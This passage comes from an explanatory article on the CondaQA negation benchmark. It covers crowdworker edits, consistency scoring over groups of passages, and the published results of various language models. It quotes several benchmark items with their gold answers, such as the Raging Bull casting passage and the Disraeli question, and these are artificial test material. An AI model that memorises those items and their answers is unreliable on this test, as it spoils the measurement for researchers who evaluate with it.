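The worker changed which statement is negated, but the negation still reaches exactly as far into the sentence as before.

This edit also makes the passage factually false, which is useful in a reading test because a model that ignores the passage and answers from what it learned about Islam in training will get the edited version wrong. The crowdworkers had no difficulty writing such falsehoods, but language models sometimes have. In *Making Language Models Robust Against Negation*, Rezaei and Blanco asked Llama-2 and GPT-4, both now old models, to add or remove negations in Wikipedia sentences, and the models kept making further changes that preserved the original meaning. The researchers suspect this happened because developers train models to be truthful.

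A third edit changes a single word. In the original, an emperor "could not exert his constitutional powers until he came of age", so the National Assembly set up a regency. The worker replaced "until" with "once". The "not" still applies to the same verb, but the emperor now lacks his powers as an adult instead of as a child. One could call this a change of scope, since the negation covers a different stretch of time, but most people would probably call it a change of date.

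In the example furthest from the definition, the original passage says that aptitude tests had shown a man to be illiterate. The scope edit says that people had assumed he was illiterate, but the tests showed that he could read the questions and answer them in writing. The "il-" still negates only "literate", so the scope of the negation is the same. The edit instead changes whether the negated statement is true according to the passage, which linguists call veridicality. In substance this is an affirmative edit, because the man can now read, and it counts as a scope edit only because the word "illiterate" is still there.

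Some scope edits leave the original negation unchanged. *Making Language Models Robust Against Negation* prints a passage in which 33% of a university's faculty belong to certain national academies, the highest share in the country "with the exception of" Rockefeller University. The worker kept that phrase and inserted a "not" into the sentence before it, so that 33% of the faculty are *not* members. The edit changes the answer from no to yes when the question is whether most of the faculty at any school other than Rockefeller are members. This is a good contrast, and a model has to understand a negation to get it right, but the worker added that negation, and the researchers had highlighted a different one.

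The released data do not mark which words each negation cue applies to, as Rezaei and Blanco point out, so nobody can tell from them how many scope edits change the scope in the linguists' sense. The table shows that nearly all the edited sentences still contain a negation and that most of the answers changed. This suggests a more practical description of a scope edit as one that changes the facts while keeping a negation in the sentence. A model's score on these edits is best read as a measure of how well it copes with such changes, not of whether it can work out the scope of a negation.

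### Paraphrases that remove the negation

One problem with paraphrase edits is that they can preserve a statement's meaning but remove its negation. One worker changed "Local tetanus is an uncommon form of the disease" to "a rare form", which is a correct paraphrase but loses the negating "un-". Another changed "not homogeneous" to "heterogeneous". A third took a sentence saying that the spy Kim Philby missed nothing about England except some friends, Colman's mustard and Worcestershire sauce, and made these "the only things he missed".

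Rezaei and Blanco found that 40.5% of the paraphrase edits contain no negation cue, although workers only had to write a sentence with the same meaning and keep the passage coherent. They believe workers found it natural to express a negated idea in positive terms. In other cases, workers replaced one negation cue with another. In a passage about semiconductors, for example, "the lack of mobile charge carriers" became "the absence of mobile charge carriers".

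Removing a negation cue isn't enough to make an edit affirmative. Replacing "uncommon" with either "rare" or "common" removes the "un-", but only "common" reverses the meaning. Of the affirmative edits, 43.6% still contain a cue, perhaps partly because many sentences have more than one. In the sentence about Philby, for example, a worker could undo the negation about England but leave "did not regret his decisions" in place. The figure may also partly reflect the method of counting, since the researchers' long list of cues includes "rather than" and "exclude".

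Paraphrase edits, like affirmative ones, can remove the negation cue, which makes the test better in one respect. If only affirmative edits removed it, a model could learn that a missing cue means a changed answer. But if the three kinds of edit are equally common, about 41% of the edited sentences without a cue are paraphrases, for which the answer should not change. The drawback is that a paraphrase edit often doesn't test negation at all. A model that handles "rare" but not "uncommon" will get the edited passage right and may fail on the original. If the edit only expressed the same negation in a harder way, one would expect the original to be easier.

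How much meaning a paraphrase has to preserve is also a matter of judgement, and depends partly on the question being asked. Rezaei and Blanco discuss machine-written paraphrases of "The lightning strikes caused no serious permanent damage." They reject "The lightning did not cause any damage" because the original allows for minor damage, but they accept "Lightning strikes caused short-term damage" as having roughly the same meaning. The original is also compatible with no damage at all, so a reader asked whether the lightning damaged anything should answer "don't know" for the original and "yes" for the accepted paraphrase.

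### The Scorsese passage

A passage about the making of Martin Scorsese's *Raging Bull* shows how an edit and a question work together. It covers Scorsese's initial reluctance, the rewriting of the screenplay, the casting and the staging of the boxing scenes. The question is whether the writers could have "specifically tailored the character to Joe Pesci's unique on-screen charisma", hoping he would take the part.

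Ravichander and colleagues print two versions that differ only in the sentence about casting. The gold answer is yes for the first, in which "Pesci was a famous actor prior to appearing in this role" but the producers had not heard of Cathy Moriarty until he suggested her. The gold answer is no for the second, in which "Pesci had not achieved fame as an actor, and neither had Moriarty", whom he suggested for her role.

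The paper does not identify which edit produced either version. Pesci was little known before *Raging Bull*, so the version in which neither actor is famous is probably the original passage or its paraphrase. In the version with a famous Pesci, the negation ("unknown") remains but applies only to Moriarty, as it should after a scope edit. An affirmative edit would presumably make both actors famous. If these guesses are right, the answer is no for the original and the paraphrase, and yes for the scope and affirmative edits.

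A reader needs to know something about how films are made to get from the passage to the answer. Writers can build a part around an actor's screen presence if they have seen it, and they have probably seen it if the actor is famous. Both versions require this same inference without stating it.

Ravichander and colleagues use the example to explain why they want to look at several versions together. In the version where Pesci is famous, a model can answer without dealing with a negation about him. In the other, it presumably has to understand that "had not achieved fame" rules out the flattering story about the writers. A model that saw only passages of the second kind might get them right through some artifact, but this is less likely if it gets both versions right.

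The gold answer "no" is open to challenge, though, because the question is whether something is *possible*, and it is possible to write a part for an actor whom the public doesn't know. Robert De Niro, who played the lead in *Raging Bull*, had noticed Pesci in a low-budget television film, so the filmmakers knew his work when hardly anyone else did. A careful model could answer "yes" to both versions, or "don't know" to the second, and be marked wrong without having misread any negation. Most readers will see what the worker meant, and a model that sees it too will match the gold answers.

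### How small the edits are

One aim of CondaQA was to have contrasting passages that differ only in their negation cue or its scope. The two casting sentences in the Scorsese passage show how far real edits can depart from this aim. Only Pesci's fame matters to the question, but the sentences also differ in word order, in the use of "role" or "movie", in their negation cues, and in whether they mention the producers. Two edits of the same original can easily be less similar to each other than either is to the original, because each was rewritten separately.

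Some edits change little more than one decisive word, such as replacing "until" with "once" or, in an affirmative edit of the passage about university faculty, "with the exception of" with "including". Others change much more, such as a scope edit to a sentence about Moocher, a cousin of the cartoon character Scrooge. In the original, Moocher looks very similar to Scrooge except that he wears tattered clothes, and unlike his rich cousin he is a sweetheart. In the edited version, he looks unlike Scrooge except that both wear tattered clothes, and he is a sweetheart just like his cousin. The edit changes three facts in one sentence, so if a model then answers a question about Moocher differently, any of the three could be the reason.

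Keeping the rest of the passage consistent can make an edit larger still. If an affirmative edit gives the emperor his constitutional powers as a child, for example, there is no reason for a regency. The worker then has to remove the regency or explain it differently, along with any later details about the regent. Leaving the other sentences alone would keep the edit small, but the passage would contradict itself and no answer would be clearly correct.

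The edits still usually leave the structure of the passage intact. The data do not mark the edited sentence, so Rezaei and Blanco took the sentence in the same position as the original one. They checked 100 of these by hand, and 96 were right. This check is weak evidence about smaller repairs elsewhere in the passage, and the edits are better described as local than minimal. One fact normally decides the answer to a given question, but changing that fact may take a whole clause.

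### Questions about implications

The Pesci question deliberately requires common sense, because matching words is often enough to answer a question about a stated fact. In a passage about the British prime minister Benjamin Disraeli, the biographer Sarah Bradford argues that his dislike of the commonplace "would not allow him to accept" how middle-class and undramatic his birth had been. A factual question would be whether Disraeli accepted the facts of his birth. A model could answer it by finding the sentence that shares the most words with the question, then answering "no" if that sentence contains a negation and "yes" otherwise. This rule would still work after an affirmative edit, which would remove the negation and change the answer to "yes", so the edit would not expose the shortcut.

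The worker instead asked whether, according to Bradford, Disraeli would have been flattered by a biography that explored his middle-class upbringing. The answer is no, because a man who wants to appear grand will not enjoy a book about his ordinary origins. The crude rule also happens to give the right answer here, but it fails on other implications. In a passage on the dataset card, first-time drug offenders "rarely serve jail time", and the question is whether an addict caught with marijuana might go to jail. The answer is yes despite the negation cue "rarely", because rare events do happen. The rule becomes less useful as more negations in passages are paired with a "yes".

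Ravichander and colleagues examined 100 questions from the test set to see what kinds of reasoning they require. In 12%, the reader has to know that one thing is a precondition for another, as in the question about bloodletting in Rome. Another 10% depend on social norms, 9% on psychology (as with Disraeli's vanity) and 7% on cause and effect. In 5%, the reader has to treat two things as mutually exclusive. In 2%, the reader has to let a part stand for the whole, for example by treating an attack by a member of al-Qaeda as an attack by al-Qaeda.

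Some of the inferences are weaker than others. According to one passage, Finland had by the 1980s extended its roads and railways to areas "not served by waterways". The question is whether a train horn would be likely to wake someone napping by a Finnish river in 1990, and the gold answer is no. The explanation is that the government probably gave priority to places away from the water. But Finland already had railways to extend, and the quoted sentence doesn't rule out that these older lines ran along rivers. A model can therefore process the "not" correctly and still answer "don't know".

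Questions about implications are therefore better at blocking shortcuts, but wrong answers to them are harder to interpret. The model may have misunderstood the negation or missed the common-sense step, or the step itself may be open to reasonable objection. Comparing versions of the passage helps somewhat. A model that answers the Pesci question correctly when he is famous has probably connected fame with writing a part for someone, so if it fails when he is not famous, misunderstanding the negation is the more likely cause.

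### How often the answers changed

Affirmative edits changed the answer to 77.7% of the questions and scope edits to 70.6%. Rezaei and Blanco describe affirmative edits as reversing the answer, which is too strong. More than a fifth of the answers stayed the same, and an answer can also change from "no" to "don't know", which is not a reversal.

There is a logical reason why undoing a negation need not reverse an answer. Let *p* be the statement that the original passage negates and *q* the thing that the question is about. In the original, "not *p*" supports "not *q*", so the answer is no. The affirmative edit makes *p* true, but it doesn't follow that *q* is true. A Disraeli who accepted his middle-class birth might still not be flattered by a book about it. Three outcomes are possible:

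- If *p* supports *q*, the answer becomes yes.
- If *p* leaves *q* open, the answer becomes "don't know".
- If something else in the passage still rules *q* out, the answer remains no.

The affirmative edit of the passage about university faculty leaves the answer unchanged. It makes 33% the highest share of academy members in the country *including* Rockefeller. No other school can have a majority of members if the highest share is 33%, so the answer is still no. The answer to the question about marijuana would probably not change either, since jail would be even more likely if first-time offenders usually went there instead of rarely.

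The rates therefore depend on both the edits and the questions. Workers who tried less hard to find questions with differing answers would presumably have produced lower rates from the same edits. Averaged over scope and affirmative edits, about a quarter of the answers stayed the same after an edit that was supposed to change the meaning. In those cases, the edit works like a paraphrase edit and tests whether a model keeps its answer. This weakens the groups only to a limited extent, since at most 22.3% of the questions can have kept the same answer through both edits. For at least 77.7% of the questions, a model that gives the same answer for every version of the passage must get at least one wrong.

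Ravichander and colleagues do not report how often paraphrase edits changed the answer. If they never did, the three kinds of edit changed the answer 49.4% of the time on average. This is close to one half, the rate at which editing removes the association between a word and an answer, according to a theory that Gardner and colleagues published in 2021. The CondaQA paper does not present a rate of one half as a goal, so the match may be a coincidence. The theory also applies to each word separately, and the average could be near one half even if some words nearly always accompany a changed answer and others hardly ever do.

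## Scoring whole groups of answers

Accuracy is calculated from each answer separately, so it doesn't show whether a model got both the original passage and its edited version right or only one of them. Gardner and colleagues therefore added a second score, which gives a model credit for a contrast set only if it answers every item correctly, including the original. CondaQA applies the same rule to groups, each made up of one question asked about the original passage and each of its edited versions. Group consistency is the share of groups in which a model answers every member correctly.

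### Groups of four and pairs

Let *r* be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and let O, P, S and A stand for the original passage and its paraphrase, scope and affirmative edits. For *N* groups,

group consistency = (1/*N*) × Σ *r*(O) × *r*(P) × *r*(S) × *r*(A).

The product is 1 only if all four answers are right, so a model that gets three of them right earns no more than one that gets none. Ravichander and colleagues also report a score for each kind of edit, which uses only the original and that one edit:

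scope consistency = (1/*N*) × Σ *r*(O) × *r*(S).

Paraphrase consistency and affirmative consistency work the same way. The score for all four passages cannot exceed the lowest of the three pair scores.

All these scores use only complete groups. Of the roughly 2,100 questions in the test portion, 1,402 still had all four passages after the verifiers' checks, for a total of 5,608 items. The other 1,632 test items count towards accuracy but not consistency. The complete groups are probably a little easier than the rest, because they contain only questions that passed the checks for every version of the passage.

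Two models with the same accuracy can differ in consistency. *How Much Consistency Is Your Accuracy Worth?* (Johnson and Marasović, 2023) illustrates this with imaginary models that answer five pairs of questions. In two of its cases, the model gets eight of the ten answers right. The table shows how many answers are right in each pair.

| | Pair 1 | Pair 2 | Pair 3 | Pair 4 | Pair 5 | Accuracy | Pair consistency |
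|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 80% | 80% |
| Model B | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 60% |

Model A's two mistakes fall in the same pair and Model B's fall in different pairs. A simple identity connects the two scores, which Jiang and Zhai (2026), in *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, spell out. Average accuracy equals the share of pairs with both answers right plus half the share with exactly one right. It follows that

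share with exactly one right = 2 × (accuracy − pair consistency),

which is 0 for Model A and 40% for Model B.

Jiang and Zhai use the identity on questions about people standing in a line. Each pair describes the same line in two ways, for example by changing "Amy is in front of Bob" to "Bob is behind Amy". The right answer is the same for both descriptions, as in CondaQA's paraphrase pairs. With 1,024 people in the line, GPT-4.1, a model from 2025, had an average accuracy of 73.1% but answered correctly for both descriptions only 56.8% of the time. In nearly a third of the pairs, its success depended on the wording.

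For pairs whose answers differ, there is an example in Yadav and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Used, Mentioned, or Condemned?*. Their test has pairs of sentences in a mix of Hindi and English. In many of them, one sentence uses a slur against a woman and the other condemns its use, and a classifier has to flag only the abusive one. Two simple classifiers both had an accuracy of 76.7%, but one got 62.6% of the pairs right and the other 52.8%. (Part of this gap could come from 90 unpaired sentences, which count only towards accuracy.)

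Whole-group scores also still separate the strongest current models. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested models on easy questions arranged in families of four. The top five models got 96% to 98% right on a single try, but averaged only 85.8% when they had to succeed on repeated tries and on close variants of a question. This standard is stricter than CondaQA's, which requires only one right answer per passage.

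*Test-Time Matching* (2025) argues that such strict scores systematically underestimate what models can do on tests that match images with captions. In Winoground, one such test, each item has two images and two captions, and the model rates how well each caption fits each image. It passes if it rates both correct pairs above both wrong ones. Four random ratings can fall in 24 orders, and 4 of them pass, so the chance of passing at random is 1/6, as *Why is Winoground Hard?* (2022) reports.

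The proposed remedy is to score the best overall matching. There are only two ways to match two captions with two images, so random guessing would be right half the time. A model that scores the correct matching higher overall would pass even if one of its individual comparisons were wrong. This makes sense when every caption belongs to exactly one image, but not for CondaQA, where two versions of a passage may or may not have the same answer, so a model cannot work out one answer by eliminating another.

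### What a reader who ignores the edit could score

A pair counts as correct only if the reader answers the question correctly for both versions of the passage. A reader who always gives the same answer to both versions can therefore score only on pairs where the edit leaves the gold answer unchanged. Scope edits changed 70.6% of the answers and affirmative edits changed 77.7%, so this reader could score at most about 29% on scope pairs and 22% on affirmative pairs.

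Ravichander and colleagues tested baselines that don't use the passage. The majority baseline answers "no" to every question. The question-only baseline is UnifiedQA-v2, a question-answering model, which they trained on CondaQA's questions and answers without the passages. Another baseline was given the question and the type of edit.

| | Accuracy | Paraphrase pairs | Scope pairs | Affirmative pairs | All four passages |
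|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling when ignoring the edit | – | near 100 | 29.4 | 22.3 | at most 22.3 |
| Always "no" | 47.8 | 51.5 | 16.5 | 8.7 | 1.4 |
| Question only | 52.3 | 48.2 | 24.4 | 24.0 | 11.8 |
| Question and type of edit | 53.9 | 50.5 | 25.8 | 25.3 | 12.4 |

Answering "no" every time gets almost half the individual questions right but only about 19 of the 1,402 groups. Affirmative edits account for much of this drop, because few questions have the answer "no" both before and after such an edit.

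The question-only baseline scored 24.0% on affirmative pairs, above the supposed ceiling of 22.3%. A model that never sees the passage can't respond to an edit, so at least 24.0% of the affirmative pairs in the 1,402 complete groups must have kept the same answer. The ceiling is therefore slightly too low, probably because the rates of changed answers and the consistency scores cover different sets of questions. The ceilings are accurate to within a few points at best.

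The question-only baseline, which doesn't see the passage, got 11.8% of whole groups right, so in at least 165 groups all four passages have the same gold answer. If the two meaning-changing edits left answers unchanged independently of each other, only 6.6% of groups (29.4% of 22.3%) would be like this. Evidently, some questions have answers that are hard to change by editing the negated sentence.

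The ceiling doesn't apply to a model that knows the type of edit, because it could answer "no" for every original and "yes" for every affirmative edit. But this extra information raised the scope and affirmative scores by less than 1.5 points. Learning how each type of edit tends to affect the answer apparently doesn't help a model much.

The best model of 2022, a larger UnifiedQA-v2 with 3 billion parameters, scored 55.7% on scope pairs and 57.2% on affirmative pairs. Both scores are far above the ceilings for a model that ignores the edits. Even if it got every pair with an unchanged answer right, it must also have correctly changed its answer on roughly 26% of all scope pairs and 35% of all affirmative pairs.

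A high score on paraphrase pairs alone doesn't show whether a model is sensitive to changes in meaning. If a paraphrase never changes the gold answer, a model that repeats its original answer gets the pair right whenever it gets the original right, so its paraphrase consistency equals its accuracy on the originals. The best model's paraphrase consistency was 72.8%, which a model with 72.8% accuracy on the originals could match this way. Always answering "no" even beats the question-only baseline on these pairs.

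### Comparing pair scores with accuracy

A model that often gets single questions wrong will also get many pairs wrong, even if it handles the edits no worse than anything else. Multiplying its accuracies on the two passages gives the pair score to expect if getting one passage right made the model no more or less likely to get the other right. Comparing the actual pair score with this product shows whether it is low or high for the model's accuracy.

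The best model's accuracy was 75.5% on original passages and 69.4% on scope edits, so the expected score for scope pairs is 0.755 × 0.694, or about 52%. The table gives the same calculation for each type of edit.

| Original plus | Accuracy on original | Accuracy on edit | Expected pair score | Observed pair score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase edit | 75.5 | 74.2 | 56.1 | 72.8 |
| Scope edit | 75.5 | 69.4 | 52.4 | 55.7 |
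| Affirmative edit | 75.5 | 71.4 | 54.0 | 57.2 |

The same two accuracies can produce a wide range of pair scores. According to a standard result that Jiang and Zhai restate, the share of pairs with both answers right can be as low as the sum of the two accuracies minus 100% (or zero, if that is negative) and as high as the lower of the two accuracies. For scope pairs the range is 45% to 69%, and the observed score is a little below the middle. For paraphrase pairs it is 50% to 74%, and the observed score is almost at the top. When the model got the original right, it nearly always got the paraphrase right too.

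Ravichander and colleagues measured the accuracies on the whole test set but the pair scores only on complete groups, which weakens these comparisons. If the complete groups are easier, the expected scores in the table are too low. For scope and affirmative pairs, only about 2.2 points of extra accuracy on each passage would raise the expected score to the observed one. Paraphrase pairs would need more than 10 points. The paraphrase result is therefore fairly safe, but the small surpluses for the other two edits could easily come from the complete groups being easier.

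A model can score close to the expected pair score without treating the two passages independently, because two tendencies can cancel out. A model tends to get both versions wrong when the subject is obscure or the question is difficult, and both right when the passage is easier, which raises the pair score. But when the gold answer changes and the model keeps its old answer, it gets at most one of the two right, which lowers the score. On paraphrase pairs, the gold answer stays the same, so both tendencies raise the score. This may be why the best model did much better than expected on paraphrases but only about as well as expected on the other edits.

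### How consistent a model could be, given its accuracy

Johnson and Marasović, who had earlier co-written CondaQA in Marasović's case, extended this kind of comparison into a general objection to reporting consistency alone. A higher consistency score can mean that a model has become more coherent across versions of a passage, or merely that it gets more answers right. To separate the two, they compare the model's consistency with the range of consistency scores possible at its accuracy.

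Take *n* pairs, and let *a* be the number of right answers out of 2*n*. The number of fully correct pairs, *c*, is highest when the right answers fall in the same pairs as far as possible. Each pair uses up two of them, so

*c*(max) = *a*/2, rounded down.

It is lowest when the wrong answers are spread over as many pairs as possible. There are 2*n* − *a* wrong answers, and each can spoil at most one pair, which leaves at least *n* − (2*n* − *a*) pairs intact. Hence

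*c*(min) = *a* − *n*, or 0 if *a* is smaller than *n*.

A model that gets eight answers right across five pairs must have either three or four pairs fully correct. Models A and B are these two extremes. When accuracy is high, the share of fully correct pairs can't vary much, since a model with 97% of its answers right must have at least 94% of its pairs right.

The possible values of *c* are not equally likely if the right answers are scattered at random. The total number of ways to place *a* right answers among 2*n* questions is

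*M*(*a*) = C(2*n*, *a*),

where C(*x*, *y*) is the number of ways to choose *y* things out of *x*. The number of these arrangements that have exactly *c* fully correct pairs is

*m*(*c*, *a*) = C(*n*, *c*) × C(*n* − *c*, *a* − 2*c*) × 2^(*a* − 2*c*).

We can derive this by first choosing which *c* pairs are fully correct. They contain 2*c* of the right answers. The remaining *a* − 2*c* must all be in different pairs, because two in the same pair would make it fully correct. The middle factor counts the ways to choose the pairs with one right answer. In each of them, that answer can be for either the original or the edited passage, which gives the powers of two.

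For five pairs and eight right answers, *M* is C(10, 8) = 45. There are C(5, 3) × C(2, 2) × 2² = 10 × 1 × 4 = 40 ways to get three fully correct pairs, and C(5, 4) × C(1, 0) × 2⁰ = 5 ways to get four. The count for four pairs can be checked by placing the two mistakes one at a time. After the first is placed, only one of the nine remaining places is in the same pair, so the chance of four fully correct pairs is 1/9, or 5 in 45.

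Relative consistency is the share of arrangements with the same accuracy in which the number of fully correct pairs is no higher than the model's own. (The paper's abstract states this definition backwards, but the paper's formula is clear.) Model A gets 45/45, or 100%, and Model B gets 40/45, or 89%. Model B scores this high despite having the lowest possible consistency because arrangements that tie with it count in its favour, and with so few pairs most arrangements do. With hundreds of pairs, ties matter much less, and a model that does about as well as chance gets a relative consistency of around 50%.

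Johnson and Marasović give an example of two models tested on 100 pairs. One has an accuracy of 65% and a consistency of 45%, and the other has 75% and 55%. The second model is better on both scores and clearly preferable, but its relative consistency is only 37.1%, compared with 93.0% for the first. If each model's correct answers were scattered at random across the pairs, the second would get about 56 pairs fully correct, one more than it actually does, and the first would get about 42, three fewer than it does. Relative consistency therefore doesn't measure which model is better. It is more useful for judging whether a training method has made a model more coherent or just more accurate.

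### Earlier results read again

The measure separates two of Gardner and colleagues' models that are equally bad on consistency alone. Their grammatical parser got 17.3% of its pairs fully right, and their model for ROPES, where a model applies a described cause to a new situation, got 17.6%. The parser's average accuracy was 55.3%, which would give about 31% of pairs fully right if the correct answers were scattered at random, and its relative consistency is close to zero. The ROPES model's accuracy was only 40.1%, which would give about 16%, and its relative consistency is 97.8%.

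The identity from Jiang and Zhai shows where the parser and the ROPES model each went wrong. The parser got exactly one answer right in about 76% of its pairs and both wrong in only 7%. It hardly ever changed its analysis after an edit, so it was right about one sentence and wrong about the other. The ROPES model got both answers wrong in about 37% of its pairs. Many of the questions seem to have been too hard for it in either version, which is a different problem from failing to change its answer after an edit.

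All these figures are approximate. Gardner and colleagues published each model's accuracy on the full original test set, so Johnson and Marasović had to assume that accuracy was similar on the sample that the editors changed.

Relative consistency can also be high when the effect is small. On MC-TACO, a test about how long or how often things happen, the model had an accuracy of 26.0%, a consistency of 8.0% and a relative consistency of 95.2%. Johnson and Marasović take this to mean that the model generalized well in the few cases it could handle. But if its correct answers were scattered at random across the pairs, consistency would still be about 6.8%, only around 1.2 points lower. With 646 pairs, even a difference that small is unlikely to arise by chance. Like a test of statistical significance, relative consistency measures how surprising a result is, and it grows with the number of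 pairs even if the difference stays the same.

Johnson and Marasović also trained two sizes of UnifiedQA-v2 on CondaQA. Their accuracy and consistency figures come from the same items, which avoids the mismatch in the earlier comparison. The published percentages all fit a set of 196 groups. The expected scores in the table are calculated from the accuracies, again assuming random scattering.

| Model | Pairs | Accuracy | Expected consistency | Observed consistency | Relative consistency |
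|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large (770 million parameters) | Paraphrase | 66.3 | 43.9 | 58.2 | 100.0 |
| Large | Scope | 66.8 | 44.6 | 42.9 | 17.1 |
| Large | Affirmative | 67.1 | 45.0 | 42.3 | 10.1 |
| 3B (3 billion parameters) | Paraphrase | 76.3 | 58.1 | 71.4 | 100.0 |
| 3B | Scope | 74.2 | 55.1 | 56.1 | 80.8 |
| 3B | Affirmative | 76.8 | 58.9 | 60.7 | 88.7 |

Both models were far more consistent on paraphrases than their accuracy would suggest. On the other two edits, both were within three points of the expected score, the larger model slightly above it and the smaller one slightly below. With 196 pairs, relative consistencies of 80.8% and 17.1% are both within the usual range for random scattering. About one random arrangement in five would score higher than the larger model on scope pairs.

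The measure is also sensitive to small changes. When Johnson and Marasović trained the smaller model with an additional objective that compares related items, it got the same number of scope pairs right but two fewer single answers. This alone raised its relative consistency from 17.1% to 30.4%. They suggest that the model unlearned a few individual answers without losing any complete pairs, but a two-answer difference could just as well be chance.

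### What random scattering leaves out

Johnson and Marasović acknowledge that their calculation treats all items as equally difficult, though real items vary in difficulty. If both passages in a pair are easy or both are hard, a model will get more pairs fully correct than it would if its correct answers were scattered at random, even if it isn't especially coherent. Some of the high relative consistency on paraphrases probably comes from this.

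A difference in accuracy between the original and edited items lowers the consistency expected if a model's answers within a pair were independent. The MC-TACO model had an accuracy of 38.0% on the originals and 14.0% on the edited items, so it would be expected to get both right in 5.3% of pairs. Squaring its average accuracy gives 6.8%. Its actual consistency of 8.0% is somewhat more impressive against the lower figure. The average hides how much harder the edited items were for the model, which limited how many pairs it could get right.

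The method extends to groups of four, but Johnson and Marasović advise against this in most cases. A high relative consistency on one pair can make the figure for the whole group misleadingly high. For example, the smaller UnifiedQA-v2 model had a relative consistency of 99.9% for all four passages together, although it did worse than expected on both scope and affirmative pairs.

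## What models scored when passages were edited

The best model that Ravichander and colleagues tested on CondaQA in 2022 answered 73.3% of the questions correctly, but it got every question right in only 42.2% of the groups. People scored 91.9% on questions and 81.6% on groups. The table gives these and other selected results as percentages. InstructGPT is an OpenAI model from 2022.

| | CondaQA items used for training | Accuracy | All four passages | Paraphrase pairs | Scope pairs | Affirmative pairs |
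|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UnifiedQA-v2-3B | 5,832 | 73.3 | 42.2 | 72.8 | 55.7 | 57.2 |
| UnifiedQA-v2-3B | 8 or 9 | 61.1 | 22.5 | 62.1 | 35.7 | 35.4 |
| InstructGPT | 8 or 9 | 60.9 | 20.3 | 63.9 | 36.4 | 34.0 |
| InstructGPT, step by step | 8 or 9 | 66.3 | 27.3 | 64.3 | 45.1 | 44.9 |
| UnifiedQA-v2-11B | none | 73.1 | 40.0 | 75.5 | 53.7 | 54.1 |
| InstructGPT | none | 54.0 | 16.3 | 55.5 | 29.9 | 27.8 |
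| People | – | 91.9 | 81.6 | 93.7 | 86.5 | 88.2 |

The human scores come from the five verifiers who checked each test question. Ravichander and colleagues counted each verifier's answer as right if it matched the most common answer among the other four. They had kept most questions only if at least four of the five verifiers agreed. This method gives a human accuracy of 100% when all five answers match and 80% when four do, so the average on these questions can't fall below 80%. A score of 91.9% means the verifiers were unanimous on roughly 60% of them. Questions whose answer is "don't know" are an exception, because the researchers settled many of those themselves. The human score therefore partly reflects the filter, though the filter presumably made the test easier for models too.

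People beat the best model by 19 points in accuracy and 39 points in consistency. The consistency gap is larger mostly because a group counts only if every answer in it is right. If right answers fell independently, people, at 91.9% accuracy, would get about 71% of groups of four fully right, and the model, at 73.3%, would get about 29%, a gap of about 42 points. The larger gap is therefore not evidence of a weakness that the accuracy scores had hidden. Finding such a weakness would require looking at which edits the model got wrong.

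### The three training conditions

In the full fine-tuning condition, Ravichander and colleagues used all 5,832 training items to adjust a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output. They repeated this five times with different random seeds and averaged the scores.

In the few-shot condition, a model had only eight or nine items to learn from. The researchers again adjusted the parameters of UnifiedQA-v2, but they gave GPT-3 and InstructGPT the solved examples in the prompt and left their parameters unchanged. In the zero-shot condition, models got no examples from CondaQA. For both conditions, the researchers divided the test set into five parts and averaged the results, using different few-shot examples for each part. This limited the cost of using OpenAI's models and the influence of any one choice of examples.

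UnifiedQA-v2 had already trained on 20 other question-answering datasets, so calling it "zero-shot" is slightly generous. Without any training on crowdworkers' edits, its largest version, with 11 billion parameters, almost matched the fine-tuned 3B model. The 3B model's accuracy fell from 69.4% with no examples to 61.1% after training on eight or nine. Ravichander and colleagues had not expected this, and neither a lower learning rate nor fewer training steps fixed it.

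GPT-3 did no better when its prompt contained the same questions with all four versions of their passages, which might have made it more sensitive to the edits. On one fifth of the test set, it got 4.9% of groups right with these examples and 6.6% with randomly chosen ones. Doubling the number of examples for InstructGPT made almost no difference.

InstructGPT improved more when the prompt told it to think step by step before answering and included one researcher's explanations for the example answers. Accuracy rose from 60.9% to 66.3% and consistency from 20.3% to 27.3%. Nearly all of the improvement came from edits meant to change the meaning. The score rose by about 9 points on scope pairs and 11 on affirmative pairs, but by less than half a point on paraphrase pairs.

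When InstructGPT answered directly, without intermediate steps, its accuracy was 68.0% on the original passages and 70.6% on the paraphrases, but only 53.4% on the scope edits and 51.8% on the affirmative edits. It evidently had trouble with passages in which a worker had changed the facts. The fine-tuned 3B model's accuracy varied much less, from 69.4% on scope edits to 75.5% on originals.

### Where the best model went wrong

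Ravichander and colleagues looked more closely at scope edits, using only questions that the fine-tuned 3B model had answered correctly for the original passage. The model also answered correctly for the edited passage 91.0% of the time when the edit left the gold answer unchanged, but only 63.2% of the time when the edit changed it. They concluded that the model is not sensitive to changes in the scope of negation.

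That conclusion is too strong. A model that ignored the edits would have scored 100% on the unchanged answers and zero on the changed ones. This model moved to the new correct answer in almost two thirds of the cases that required it, and moved away from a correct answer in only 9% of the cases that didn't. It responded to the edits, but not reliably enough. (The two sets contain different questions, so part of the difference between 91.0% and 63.2% could come from the difficulty of the questions.)

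People's scores give a rough idea of reliable performance. Their accuracy was 91.9%, and they scored 86.5% on scope pairs. Dividing the second figure by the first suggests that a person who was right about the original was also right about the scope edit about 94% of the time. The same calculation gives about 76% for the model.

For affirmative edits, the researchers took 1,080 pairs in which undoing the negation changed the gold answer. The model changed its prediction in 43.5% of them. Their conclusion here was more favorable, that models are sensitive to negation to some extent, because earlier studies had found models that mostly ignored it. The gap between 43.5% and 63.2% doesn't show that affirmative edits were harder. The 63.2% covers only questions that the model had got right for the original, while the 43.5% apparently includes ones it had got wrong and counts any change of answer,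 correct or not. The 43.5% also doesn't fit well with the model's 57.2% on affirmative pairs, so it may come from a different sample or training run, and it deserves less weight than the scope result.

Some of the missed changes may involve questions whose answer is "don't know". The 770-million-parameter UnifiedQA-v2 did best on questions whose answer was "no" and almost never answered "don't know". The 3B model behaved similarly, though it did better on "don't know". An edit that removes a reason for "no" without giving a reason for "yes" makes "don't know" the correct answer, which these models tended not to give. The smaller model also did worse on long questions, which people could still answer reliably. About half of the test questions have more than 20 tokens.

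Unfamiliar negation cues had little effect on accuracy. On original passages, the 3B model scored 74.4% when the cue had never appeared in CondaQA's training portion and 73.7% when it had. The smaller model scored 68.0% on new cues and 70.5% on familiar ones. Both models had been trained on a great deal of other text before fine-tuning, so few of the cues were new words to them. The main difficulty seems instead to be working out what a negated statement implies after an edit.

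### Later training methods

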